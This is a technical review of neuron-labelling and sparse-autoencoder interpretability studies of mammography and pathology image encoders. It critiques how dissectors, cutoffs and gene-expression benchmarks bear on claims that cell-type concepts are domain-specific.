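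Salahuddin and colleagues used Mammo-CLIP as a dissector, and they also used its image encoder as the mammography model whose neurons they wanted to label. The general model is the same encoder before any training on mammograms.

Their concept set has 763 entries, of which 369 concern mammography and 394 are common English words for materials, natural things, objects and colours. The mammography concepts came from two radiologists, the generated VinDr-Mammo reports, the recorded findings and BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images. They cover anatomy, locations, findings, interpretations and follow-up.

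To decide which labels to count, the researchers adapted a rule from *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which counts a neuron's label only if its score exceeds the layer's average. That study used a relative cutoff because scores depend on the concepts and probe images, so a fixed one would not carry over from one dataset to another. With each model's own average as the cutoff, roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer passed in all four vision transformers studied. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this method can hide real differences in how interpretable the models are.

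*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* instead uses the higher of the two models' average scores as the cutoff for both. This was the mammography model's average at all three layers examined. The shared cutoff makes differences between the models visible, but it also penalises a model whose scores are low because of its dissector.

The paper describes the average as covering all pairs of neurons and concepts, which cannot be the whole rule. With λ = 1, the ratio of a concept's fit to its average fit must average 1 across the layer. For each concept, at least one neuron therefore scores zero or more. The average score is zero or less, so all 763 concepts would pass. The reported counts make more sense if the average covers only each neuron's best label, as it does for Dorszewski and colleagues.

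### What the two models appeared to learn

The main comparison used mammograms from VinDr-Mammo as probe images. The mammography model had substantially more distinct labels above the cutoff than the general model, for both mammography and everyday concepts. Findings and interpretations were consistently among the mammography model's leading categories. The general model's middle layers matched mammography categories, but its last layer had a mix of labels that included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

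The mammography model learned 298 of the 763 concepts by this measure. It learned 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) and 58 of the 394 others (15%).

Salahuddin and colleagues interpret the everyday labels as a sign that the mammography model still learns general concepts. A few colour or material words might suit a mammogram, but most everyday objects cannot appear in one. CLIP-Dissect always picks the best available concept, even when none fits, so many of these labels may be wrong. If so, the cutoff does not reliably remove wrong labels, and some of the mammography labels could be wrong too.

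Many of the 129 missed concepts overlapped in wording with concepts the model had learned, such as "extremely" and "extremely dense". Removing the overlapping ones left 54 distinct concepts. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, including "radial folds" and "subcapsular line", so a model trained only on mammograms should miss them.

Another six mention architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of shape, often without a visible mass. This is a real gap because the finding is clinically important and does appear on mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that it is subtle and may be rare in the training data. It could also be rare among the probe images. SoftWPMI uses a neuron's top 100 images, so if fewer than 100 show distortion, even a neuron that detects it perfectly will have other images in its top 100, which lowers its score. The study therefore cannot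 establish whether the model lacks the concept or the probe images contain too few examples to test it well.

### The dissector changes with the target

The main comparison uses Mammo-CLIP as the dissector for the mammography model. For the general model, it uses the ImageNet image encoder and the BioClinicalBERT text encoder, which were trained separately, according to the paper's description. These two encoders were not trained to give a mammogram and its description similar embeddings, so there is no reason to expect the product of an image embedding and a text embedding to be higher when the phrase fits the image. A general-model neuron that responds perfectly to calcifications could therefore be labeled "goblet".

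The mammography model has the opposite advantage, because it is also the dissector's image encoder. Its last-layer neurons feed into the same image embeddings used to fill the dissector's table, so the neurons and the table are bound to agree to some extent. Mammo-CLIP was also trained on VinDr-Mammo images with generated reports, and those reports supplied some of the phrases in the concept set.

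Salahuddin and colleagues ran two further comparisons in their appendix. One used ordinary CLIP as the dissector for both targets, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs as probes. The other kept the dissectors from the main comparison but mixed photographs with the mammograms. The paper does not include the comparison in the last row of the table.

| Probe images | Dissector for general model | Dissector for mammography model | Model with more concepts |
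|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Separately trained encoders | Mammo-CLIP | Mammography |
| Photographs | CLIP | CLIP | General |
| Both | Separately trained encoders | Mammo-CLIP | Mammography |
| Mammograms | Mammo-CLIP | Mammo-CLIP | Not tested |

With CLIP as the dissector and photographs as the probes, the general model had more general concepts and more mammography concepts. Some of the mammography concepts may be words such as "rod-like" that also describe everyday objects. When the probes include no mammograms, a network that has never trained on mammograms can evidently receive more mammography labels than one that has. The number of these labels is therefore poor evidence of mammographic knowledge unless the probes and dissector are suitable.

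In the mixed comparison, the general model had no concept category above the cutoff, although the probes included the kind of photograph it had trained on. Salahuddin and colleagues take this to mean that models trained only on general images struggle to form strong concept associations across domains. A likelier explanation is that the dissector in the mixed comparison could not match images to words, since the same network had many labels when CLIP was the dissector and the probes were photographs. The two comparisons also differ in their probes and cutoff, so they don't cleanly test the dissector, but the contrast between them makes the main result hard to attribute to the target.

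The missing control is to label both target models with Mammo-CLIP, using the same mammograms and concepts. If the general model still had far fewer mammography labels, the separately trained encoders could no longer explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the original result would be mostly due to the dissector. Mammo-CLIP would still favour the mammography model, whose encoder it shares, so a small gap would be weak evidence of a difference between the models. Equal label counts would be strong evidence of shared concepts because they would occur despite that advantage. A second, independently trained mammography dissector would remove most of the bias. A third target with random weights would show how many labels the procedure assigns to an untrained network.

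Even Mammo-CLIP is weak at matching images to phrases, the skill that labelling relies on. Ghosh and colleagues tested how well it could classify VinDr-Mammo images this way, without further training, and compared the results with those of linear probes on its image embeddings.

| Concept | Matching images to phrases | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Mass (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
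| Breast density (accuracy) | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Density has four categories, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A probe can read density and calcification from the image encoder, but matching images to phrases recovers much less, and CLIP-Dissect depends on that matching for its labels. This problem goes beyond mammography. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron labels, lists as a drawback of CLIP-Dissect that its labels come from a model that is itself hard to interpret.

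Even a fair version of the comparison would test only for single neurons dedicated to a concept, so it would miss a concept that the general model spreads across many neurons.

### Labels that follow a keyword

The five concepts that best matched neuron 242 in the mammography model's last layer all contained the word "calcification", and the neuron's top five images all showed several calcifications. A radiologist confirmed that benign skin calcification, cluster calcification and benign calcification were present. Secretory calcification was not. The fifth concept, "stable calcification", refers to a calcification that has not changed over time, which the model cannot determine because it processes one image at a time.

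Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the match depends mainly on the word "calcification" and little on the rest of the phrase. This would be expected if the text encoder gives similar embeddings to phrases that share a keyword. The phrases' columns in the dissector's table would then be almost identical, and small differences would decide which phrase becomes the label. The neuron may well respond to calcifications, or to bright spots in general, but its label is not reliable evidence of whether the calcifications are stable, secretory or benign.

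Neuron 451 seems to respond to breast implants. The researchers probed it with 84 images from EMBED, an American mammography collection, half of which showed implants. Four of its five top images contained an implant, and four of its five best concepts mentioned implants. One of those concepts was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms cannot show.

The image evidence for this neuron is weaker than it looks. If a neuron ranked these 84 images at random, at least four of its top five would contain implants about 18% of the time, and the last layer has many neurons to choose from. Because the probe set was small, all 84 images also counted towards every neuron's label, and only their order distinguished one neuron from another. A better test would check whether the neuron separates all 42 implant images from the other 42.

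Keywords also distort the count of learned concepts, because the number of distinct labels depends partly on how finely the concept set divides a subject. The set contains 79 concepts related to calcification, many of them close variants. If ten neurons all detect bright spots, the model appears to have learned ten concepts when each neuron gets a different variant as its label, but only one when they all get the same label.

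Newer methods address parts of this problem. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the labelling process and includes a case study on skin lesions, using a vision-language model trained for that domain. *LINE* (2026) starts from a fixed vocabulary, then has a language model propose better labels and tests them on generated images. One neuron was first labelled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting. Applying LINE to mammograms would require an image generator that can draw one kind of calcification and not another. Neither method could make "stable calcification" testable from one image.

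### What fine-tuning changed

Salahuddin and colleagues also fine-tuned the mammography model on four tasks and labelled the neurons in the resulting classifiers. These comparisons are fairer than the main one because they all used Mammo-CLIP as the dissector. Average scores rose at every layer examined, even though fine-tuning had moved the model's weights away from those of the dissector's image encoder. Shared weights therefore cannot be the only source of high scores.

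The classifier for suspicious calcifications, which reached an AUC of 0.975, gained calcification labels in its middle and last layers relative to the original model. The last layer gained seven labels for the form of a calcification, including "eggshell calcification", "rim-like calcification" and "skin calcification", but lost others, including "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. Several of the new labels describe benign calcifications, which is odd for a model trained to find suspicious ones.

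The consulting radiologists pointed out that benign calcifications can be larger and denser, and so easier to see. Recognising benign forms would also help a classifier rule them out. But Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge that the change may only reflect the keyword. Fine-tuning could have strengthened the response to calcifications in general, and small differences between phrases could then have determined which labels appeared. Checking whether the top images for the neurons labelled "eggshell calcification" show eggshell calcifications would help decide between these explanations.

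Fine-tuning on mass detection barely changed the number of mass labels. The density classifier had slightly fewer density labels in its middle and last layers than the original model, although it chose the right density category for 86% of images. The trade-off between specialisation and generalisation that Salahuddin and colleagues describe does not easily explain why a model would lose concepts belonging to its own task. Perhaps more of the classifier's neurons share the same few labels because it needs only four categories. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to distinguish eight types of blood cell, the number of distinct labels similarly fell in the late layers, while the share for colours and textures grew. They probed the models with everyday images, however, so the labels describe responses to those images and not to blood cells.

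A small fall in density labels may also come from the dissector rather than from any change in what the classifier represents, since Mammo-CLIP was right only 15% of the time when it matched mammograms to density phrases.

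## Cell-type features in a pathology model and an ImageNet model

CLIP-Dissect uses a second model to match images to words, so that model's weaknesses affect the labels. Features for cell types can be tested more directly because software can count cells. If a feature tracks plasma cells, its value should rise with the number of plasma cells in the image. Le and colleagues applied this test to sparse features from a pathology encoder and an ImageNet-trained encoder. Some features in the pathology encoder closely tracked the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes (another type of immune cell), while even the best matches in the ImageNet encoder were weak. They concluded that such features are unique to the pathology model, the first direct claim of this kind. The evidence that the pathology model has these features is good, but a comparison with one ImageNet model cannot rule out that other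 general models have them too.

### Two encoders and one recipe

The pathology encoder is PLUTO, a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters from PathAI, a company that develops AI for pathology. PathAI trained it without labels on 195 million image tiles from 158,852 slides, which came from more than 50 sites and 11 scanners (Juyal, Padigela et al., 2024, *PLUTO*). The training builds on DINOv2, a method in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different crop of the same image. PathAI added a task in which PLUTO reconstructs hidden parts of each tile, and a separate loss term for the coarse structure and fine detail of the reconstruction.

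The general model has the same architecture and was trained on ImageNet with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Both encoders produce 384 numbers per image, so the same sparse autoencoder setup gives each 3,072 features. This makes the comparison fairer, since an encoder with more features would be more likely to produce a match by chance.

For each of five cell types, Le and colleagues looked for the sparse feature whose values correlated best with the number of cells of that type across images. The cell counts came from another PathAI model.

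PLUTO and the counting model come from the same company, and their training data may overlap. Juyal and colleagues enriched PLUTO's training images with regions that pathologists had marked in more than four million annotations, although they discarded the labels. If the counting model learned from some of the same annotations, the two models could share systematic errors, and the correlations would overstate how well the features track real cells. Random counting errors would instead lower the correlations.

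For *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting sparse features, two pathologists examined features from UNI, another pathology encoder, without knowing how the tool had classified them. They judged 82% of the feature panels to be monosemantic. This supports the general idea that pathology encoders yield features experts recognise, but the pathologists did not assess the PLUTO features or the counts behind them.

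### Two cell types out of five

The table gives the best correlation between a PLUTO feature and the count of each cell type. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the count that the feature accounts for.

| Cell type | Best correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
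| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

Only plasma cells and lymphocytes have a feature that correlates closely with them. The paper plots the ImageNet model's weaker correlations without stating their values, so the gap between the two models is known only roughly.

PLUTO's embedding contains plenty of information about cancer, even though no single feature accounts for more than 14% of the variation in the number of cancer cells. Juyal and colleagues trained a linear probe on the frozen embedding to decide whether a piece of lymph node contained tumour. It was right 96.2% of the time on slides from a hospital it had not trained on, where guessing would score 50%. Cancer cells from different organs look different, so the autoencoder may divide them among several features that each cover a few kinds. A model can thus encode a cell type without having one feature that follows its count, and this could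 also be true of plasma cells in the ImageNet model.

### How pure is the plasma-cell feature?

The feature that best follows plasma cells is number 1736 in the dictionary, or SAE-1736. A high correlation doesn't make it monosemantic, because a feature can follow plasma cells and respond to other cells too. Le and colleagues therefore also measured how widely a feature's response spreads over the five cell types, using entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the response that belongs to cell type *i*, and the five shares add up to 1, the entropy is

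H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

A feature that responds to only one cell type has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest, at log₁₀ 5 or about 0.70, when the response is split equally among the five cell types, with a share of 0.2 each.

SAE-1736 has an entropy of 0.42, and the best of PLUTO's 384 original dimensions has an entropy of 0.65. Plasma cells would account for about 73% of SAE-1736's response and about 40% of the original dimension's if the other four cell types split the rest equally. SAE-1736 is as mixed as a feature that responds equally to 2.6 cell types. For the original dimension, the equivalent number is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5.

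The sparse autoencoder therefore helps a good deal, but its showcase feature is still not close to responding to only one cell type. Part of the improvement may come from having eight times as many candidates to choose from.

The score could make a feature look more or less polysemantic than it is. Plasma cells and lymphocytes often gather in the same inflamed tissue, so even a perfect plasma-cell detector would be active on many images full of lymphocytes, which would raise its entropy. The score also covers only five cell types, so a polysemantic feature that responded to plasma cells and to a certain shade of purple could score a perfect 0.

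A more direct check is to change a feature's value and see how the image changes. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from Virchow2, a larger pathology encoder. They also trained a separate network to generate tissue images from embeddings. When they raised the value of a lymphocyte feature and held the others fixed, the generated tissue contained more lymphocytes. Doing the same with SAE-1736 would show whether anything besides plasma cells changes, including properties that nobody thought to measure.

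### From colour to cells

Le and colleagues also looked for features in PLUTO's earlier layers. They found colour features in layers 1 to 6 and cell features in later layers. A plasma-cell feature appeared only from layer 10 of 12.

The order is plausible because a few pixels are enough to determine a colour, whereas recognising a plasma cell requires the position of the nucleus within the cell and the pattern inside the nucleus. The order also fits the transfer experiments of Raghu and colleagues, in which networks reused features from photographs mostly in their lowest stages. Colour features could well be shared with general models, but some may be domain-specific. The usual stain turns nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, and a feature tuned to those two shades would be of little use in photographs.

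PLUTO may detect plasma cells before layer 10. If the features for earlier layers come from the CLS token, as the final embedding does, they show only when information about plasma cells reaches that token, and the patch tokens could carry it several layers earlier.

These depths apply to one small encoder, and cell features may appear at other depths in a larger network. *PLUTO-4* (2025) describes PathAI's successors to this encoder.

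### Other tissue, stains and scanners

A feature is less useful if it works only on the slides used to find it. Le and colleagues also found biologically relevant features when they repeated the analysis on slides from CPTAC, an American collection of tumour samples. However, the encoder, PLUTO, was trained on public and company slides from many sites, so tissue that is new to the autoencoder may not be new to the encoder.

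They also tested the effect of changing the stain and the scanner, which alters an image without changing the biology. They found that PLUTO becomes robust to non-biological factors such as scanner type in its deeper layers. Another pathology encoder, H-Optimus-0, shows a similar pattern. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) took 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five devices, and used the embedding of a tile from one scanner to find the same tile among images from the others. The task is hard because neighbouring tiles look almost identical. Matching became reliable only in the last few layers of H-Optimus-0.

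However, PLUTO's last layers are probably robust only relative to its early layers. Filiot and colleagues tested ten other pathology encoders, and all of them remained sensitive to where a slide came from. They grouped lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals by the similarity of their embeddings from one of these encoders, Phikon-v2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) also found scanner bias in several encoders in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. PLUTO was trained on images from 11 scanners and may do better than most encoders.

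A change of scanner can also affect a sparse feature without affecting its correlation with cell counts. Filiot and colleagues found that switching scanners shifts H-Optimus-0's embeddings by a nearly constant amount. Call the shift δ, and let *e* be the row of the autoencoder's matrix that belongs to one feature. Before the ReLU, the feature's value changes from

e·x + b to e·x + e·δ + b

Unless *e* and δ are at right angles, every image's value shifts by the same amount, e·δ. As long as the values stay above zero, the feature's correlation with plasma cells is the same on both scanners, but a fixed threshold for "contains plasma cells" would fail. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar effect in diagnostic models. When identical slides were scanned on different scanners, the AUC stayed largely stable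 but the accuracy of the predicted probabilities changed. A feature that correlates well on CPTAC slides may therefore still need recalibrating for each laboratory.

### Does the ImageNet model lack these features?

These tests don't address whether the features are "unique", which depends entirely on the comparison with the ImageNet model. PLUTO's training differed from that model's in more than the kind of image. It used more than a hundred times as many images, a newer method with extra tasks, and regions chosen with the help of pathologists, any of which could produce cleaner features. Training a network with DINO on about a million pathology tiles, then comparing it with the ImageNet model, would isolate the effect of the kind of image.

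The ImageNet model may also encode the information in its patch embeddings, which the study did not examine. Juyal and colleagues write that PLUTO's CLS token lacks the detail needed to classify single cells, so for that task they added the embeddings of the four patches at the centre of the tile. A count over a whole tile requires less detail, but the concern is greater for a network trained on ImageNet, because its CLS token learned to summarise photographs that mostly have one clear subject. Its patch embeddings could encode small dark nuclei that the CLS token omits.

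Even information that reaches the embedding may not get a sparse feature. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the embedding from a few active features, so it uses them for whatever makes embeddings differ most. Suppose that stain colour causes most of the differences between tissue images in the ImageNet model, and plasma cells account for 0.5% of the variation. Leaving out plasma cells then adds at most 0.5% of the total variation to the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may well have no feature for them. A linear probe can still recover the plasma cell count by giving that small signal a large weight. In PLUTO, plasma cells probably cause more of the variation. That would be a real difference in how prominent the concept is, but both encoders would still represent it.

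General models retain a fair amount of information about tissue. Juyal and colleagues compared PLUTO with a DINOv2 model of the same size trained on natural images. They froze both encoders and trained classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish two types of lung cancer and to score HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. The table gives AUCs in per cent.

| Task | Slides | PLUTO | General model |
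|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | Same source as training | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Lung cancer type | Different source | 91.2 | 81.9 |
| HER2 score | Same source as training | 89.5 | 83.4 |
| HER2 score | Different source | 93.7 | 88.7 |

The general model performs almost as well as the pathology model on lung cancer, but falls further behind when the slides come from a different source. These tasks don't require cell counts, so they don't show whether a probe could read the number of plasma cells. Later evidence suggests that a probe could probably recover at least some of this information. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) could read cell identities from general models, though less accurately than from pathology models. Sparse features from both kinds of model tracked some identities equally well.

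The evidence supports only the claim that PLUTO has a sparse feature largely dedicated to plasma cells and that one ImageNet model, put through the same procedure, does not. The result is still interesting because the two networks have the same architecture and dictionary size.

### "Universality" within one encoder

Le and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between features from two sparse autoencoders trained on PLUTO, which they call universality. The result shows that the features are stable across separately trained dictionaries, whereas a feature that appeared in only one might be an accident of training. The universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues concerns different networks, so this result is not evidence for it. Testing that hypothesis would require a second encoder, with its features matched to PLUTO's on the same images.

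The lymphocyte feature in Virchow2 hints that some cell features recur across pathology encoders. But two features with the same name can respond quite differently to the same images, and nobody has yet matched the two lymphocyte features.

The claim that the cell features are unique to the pathology model first appears in the expanded version of December 2024. The abstract of the first version, from July 2024, presents a preliminary investigation of cell shape, tissue and gene expression in PLUTO's embedding. Neither that abstract nor the one for a NeurIPS workshop that year makes a claim about general models. The version for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop is titled *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, which is more cautious than the 2024 workshop title, which began "Learning Biologically Relevant Features". Its abstract adds that sparse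 autoencoders have limitations and that complete monosemanticity needs more work. It keeps the uniqueness claim, which still rests on a comparison with a single model trained on natural images.

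## Eleven encoders tested against gene expression

The PLUTO study compared PLUTO with only one ImageNet model, so it could not show whether other general models have features for cell types. Vilars and colleagues tested eight pathology encoders and three general ones with a benchmark called BioScore, which measures how closely an encoder's sparse features follow 52 cell types. Every pathology encoder scored higher than every general one, but the general models did about as well on some cells, including T cells and B cells (the two main kinds of lymphocyte). For most cell types, the two groups of encoders differ in degree, but plasma cells, the main example in the PLUTO study, come much closer to being a domain-specific concept.

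### Gene expression in place of expert labels

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, but each cell type uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA molecules called transcripts, and the number of transcripts is the gene's expression. Genes that are active mainly in one cell type can serve as markers for it. For example, many transcripts of MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 in one place indicate plasma cells. Spatial transcriptomics measures expression in intact tissue, so it also records where the transcripts were.

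BioScore relies on Xenium, a commercial system that makes the transcripts of preselected genes fluoresce and photographs the tissue over several rounds. In *High resolution mapping of the tumor microenvironment*, Janesick, Shelansky and colleagues (2023) used 15 rounds of imaging to identify transcripts of 313 genes in a breast cancer section. They then applied the standard pathology stain to the section so that they could compare an ordinary pathology image with the gene map.

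Such maps can replace expert labels because hand-labelled collections are either coarse or narrow. *STHELAR, a multi-tissue dataset linking spatial transcriptomics and histology* (Giraud-Sauveur, Blampey and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these collections. PanNuke covers 19 tissue types but sorts cells into only five classes, while NuCLS has 13 classes but covers only breast cancer. Gene expression is also independent of how cells look, so transcript counts cannot share an image model's errors, as the cell counts in the PLUTO study could.

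Xenium detects only the genes on its panel, and results depend on the panel's design, as *Psoriasis as a spatial immune ecosystem* notes in a comparison of such methods. The panels behind BioScore range from about 280 to 5,000 genes. None included the main markers of fibroblasts or liver cells, so the benchmark leaves out both cell types.

Vilars and colleagues used 27 sections from 13 organs in the STHELAR collection and cut them into 112,056 patches. Each patch is 120 microns wide and can hold dozens of cells, so BioScore tests whether a feature is active in patches rich in a cell type, not whether it identifies individual cells.

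### From embeddings to 3,000 groups

For each encoder, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of 1.29 million patches, without using gene data. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and about 64 features were active per patch.

This recipe gives CLIP 6,144 features and Virchow, a large pathology encoder, 20,480. Since BioScore keeps the best match for each cell type, Virchow would have had over three times as many chances to match by luck. The researchers therefore clustered each encoder's features into 3,000 groups, putting features together if their decoder columns point in similar directions. A group's activation in a patch is its share of everything active there:

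a(g) = (sum of the values of the features in g) / (sum of the values of all features)

If all the active features add up to 10 and two features in the group have values of 1.5 and 0.5, the group's activation is 0.2. Grouping was a precaution that made little difference, since without it no encoder's score changed by more than 0.008 and the ranking stayed the same.

### Maps of 52 cell identities

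In BioScore, a cell identity is a cell type defined by a set of marker genes. The markers come from CellMarker, a database that links genes to cell types reported in papers. Vilars and colleagues kept markers supported by at least two papers, dropped cell types that the panels could not measure or the sections did not contain, and merged cell types whose maps were nearly identical. This left 52 identities, 31 of them immune cells.

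To map an identity, they divided the count of each marker in a patch by the count expected from the gene's usual frequency and the number of transcripts in the patch. They averaged the base-2 logarithms of these ratios across the markers and set negative averages to zero. A score of 2 means the markers are about four times as common as expected. One abundant gene cannot easily produce a high score by itself. For example, if three markers are at eight times, one times and one-eighth of their expected levels, the logarithms are 3, 0 and −3, and the score is zero.

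A pathologist checked that the maps made sense on the stained sections. Even so, the markers for a cell identity can also pick up other cells. The researchers discarded one set of markers for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, because it turned out to follow ovarian cancer. Names such as "SOX9+ CD44+ stem-like cancer cell" also deserve some caution, since other cells may express those genes.

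### Correlation minus impurity

Each identity *s* receives the group *g* with the highest quality:

Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − λ U(g, s)

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activation and the identity's map across patches, λ is 3, and *U* is the impurity, which measures how far the group also follows other identities. Unlike the entropy score in the PLUTO study, it allows for cell types that live together, by subtracting the correlation that co-occurrence alone would produce:

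excess(g, s′) = max(0, ρ(g, s′) − ρ(s, s′) ρ(g, s))

*U* is the square root of the average squared excess over all other identities *s′* that share a section with *s*.

Suppose plasma cells and T cells often occur in the same patches, so their maps correlate at 0.5, and two groups are candidates to represent plasma cells.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with plasma cells | 0.60 | 0.65 |
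| Correlation with T cells | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| T-cell correlation expected from co-occurrence | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.275 |
| Quality, with no other identities | 0.60 | −0.175 |

Group B correlates slightly better with plasma cells than Group A does, but it correlates almost as well with T cells and looks more like a general immune-cell feature. Group A's correlation with T cells is exactly what a pure plasma-cell feature would show, so Group A receives no penalty and scores higher.

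The penalty gets weaker as the panel grows. If there were 25 other identities and group B had an excess only for T cells, group B would have a *U* of 0.055 and a quality of 0.485. It would still score below group A, but by much less. Like the entropy score, impurity doesn't measure responses to things outside the panel, such as stain colour.

The penalty mainly affects which groups are matched. Without it, the 52 identities are matched to 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the encoder. With λ at 3, they are matched to 46 to 51. The encoders rank in the same order at every λ tested from 0.25 to 3.75.

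### The ranking, with and without a probe

BioScore averages the quality over the identities in each of five cell classes, then averages the five results. Vilars and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict each identity's map from the embedding. They tested the probe on each section after training it on the others. This requires an identity to be clearly present on at least two sections, and 27 identities are. The table gives BioScore, the average quality on those 27 identities, and the average correlation between the probe's predictions and the maps.

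| Encoder | Trained on | BioScore (52) | Quality (27) | Probe (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | Pathology | 0.371 | 0.295 | 0.537 |
| H-Optimus-1 | Pathology | 0.369 | 0.289 | 0.513 |
| UNI2 | Pathology | 0.361 | 0.287 | 0.509 |
| Virchow2 | Pathology | 0.356 | 0.286 | 0.512 |
| UNI | Pathology | 0.356 | 0.267 | 0.484 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Pathology | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.482 |
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology | 0.331 | 0.256 | 0.487 |
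| CHIEF | Pathology | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.436 |
| DINOv3-L | General images | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.346 |
| DINOv2-L | General images | 0.223 | 0.156 | 0.344 |
| CLIP | General images | 0.214 | 0.165 | 0.333 |

Random variation in autoencoder training is too small to explain the gap between the two families. The researchers trained five autoencoders per encoder from different random starts, and the standard deviation of BioScore was at most 0.014, while the smallest gap between a pathology encoder and a general one was 0.067. Scores for single identities were much less stable. CHIEF's score for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, apparently because a dedicated feature emerged in only some of the runs.

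All the pathology encoders also score higher than the general models on the probe. On the same 27 identities, the general models' average score is 69% of the pathology encoders' average on the probe and 60% on the quality of the matched groups. General models therefore encode much of the information about cells, and their features are only somewhat less dedicated to cell types than the probe results would suggest.

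"Dedicated" overstates how closely the groups in any of these encoders match the maps. For the 27 identities, Virchow's matched groups have an average correlation of 0.37 with the maps, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

### Which cells separate the encoders

The averages hide large differences between cells. The next table gives average correlations with the identity's map, first for the matched group and then for the probe.

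| Cell identity | Group, pathology | Group, general | Probe, pathology | Probe, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic hormone cells | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Plasma cells (antibody-secreting) | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| T cells | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| B cells | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Fat cells | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Mast cells | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

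The plasma-cell results support the PLUTO study in both senses of having a concept. The general models' groups track plasma cells poorly, and a probe on their embeddings does not do much better. On a second plasma-cell identity, defined by different markers, the probe averages 0.48 for pathology encoders and 0.07 for general ones. This makes it less likely that general models represent plasma cells well but spread the information across many units.

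Lymphocytes were the other cell type with a strong feature in PLUTO, but here DINOv3-L, a general vision model, has a group that follows T cells at 0.65, about the same as Virchow's at 0.66. This shows that a sparse feature for lymphocytes is not unique to pathology encoders, though it does not directly refute the PLUTO result because the two studies differ in their encoders, patch sizes and reference data.

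A plausible reason is that T cells and B cells often crowd together in dense areas of small dark nuclei, which a general model can detect as a texture. Fat cells look like large empty bubbles. An encoder needs finer distinctions to find plasma cells or the small islands of hormone cells in the pancreas, and it is unlikely to learn those distinctions from photographs.

The T cell results also show that an encoder can be good at one kind of representation and not the other. CHIEF has the lowest probe score for T cells of any pathology encoder, at 0.83, but it has the group that follows them best, at 0.73. For a given identity, the ranking of the eight pathology encoders by probe score usually agrees only weakly with their ranking by BioScore.

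For pancreatic hormone cells, a single group scores higher in the table than a probe that can use the whole embedding, but the two scores come from different tests. The probe is tested on a section left out of its training, whereas BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups and scores it on the same patches used to pick it. The autoencoder's training set also included those sections. This probably inflates the scores of all eleven encoders. The risk is greatest for the 25 identities left out of the probe comparison, because most are clearly present on only one section. A group that responds to something peculiar to that section, such as its stain, could be mistaken for a cell feature.

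### Size, data and magnification

Some pathology encoders are much larger than the general models, which could give them an advantage unrelated to the kind of image they learned from. *CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 632 million parameters for Virchow and 1.1 billion for H-Optimus-1, against 300 million for DINOv3-L. But UNI and Phikon-v2 have about 304 million, and CHIEF's image encoder has only 27.5 million. All three outscore the general models, so size cannot explain the gap.

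The number of training images cannot explain the difference in scores either. DINOv3 learned from the 1,689 million images in LVD-1689M, according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images* (2025). The closest match in the benchmark is between Phikon-v2 and DINOv2-L, which have the same size and a similar training method. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) reports that Phikon-v2 learned from 460 million pathology tiles and DINOv2-L from 142 million photographs. Phikon-v2 scored 0.331 and DINOv2-L scored 0.223. The extra images might explain some of that gap, but UNI scored 0.356 with only about 100 million. Comparing Phikon-v2 with DINOv2-L gives much better evidence that the kind of image matters than comparing PLUTO with its ImageNet counterpart, though DINOv2-L, unlike Phikon-v2, learned from a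 larger teacher model.

Magnification could also favour the pathology encoders, since most of them were trained at 20×, the magnification BioScore uses. Vilars and colleagues repeated the test at 40×, where a patch covers a quarter of the area. Every encoder's score fell, but the gap between the families stayed between 0.119 and 0.149, compared with 0.126 at 20×. Within the pathology family, UNI2 overtook Virchow. CHIEF was trained at 10×, which the study did not test, so its last place among the pathology encoders may partly reflect a mismatch in magnification.

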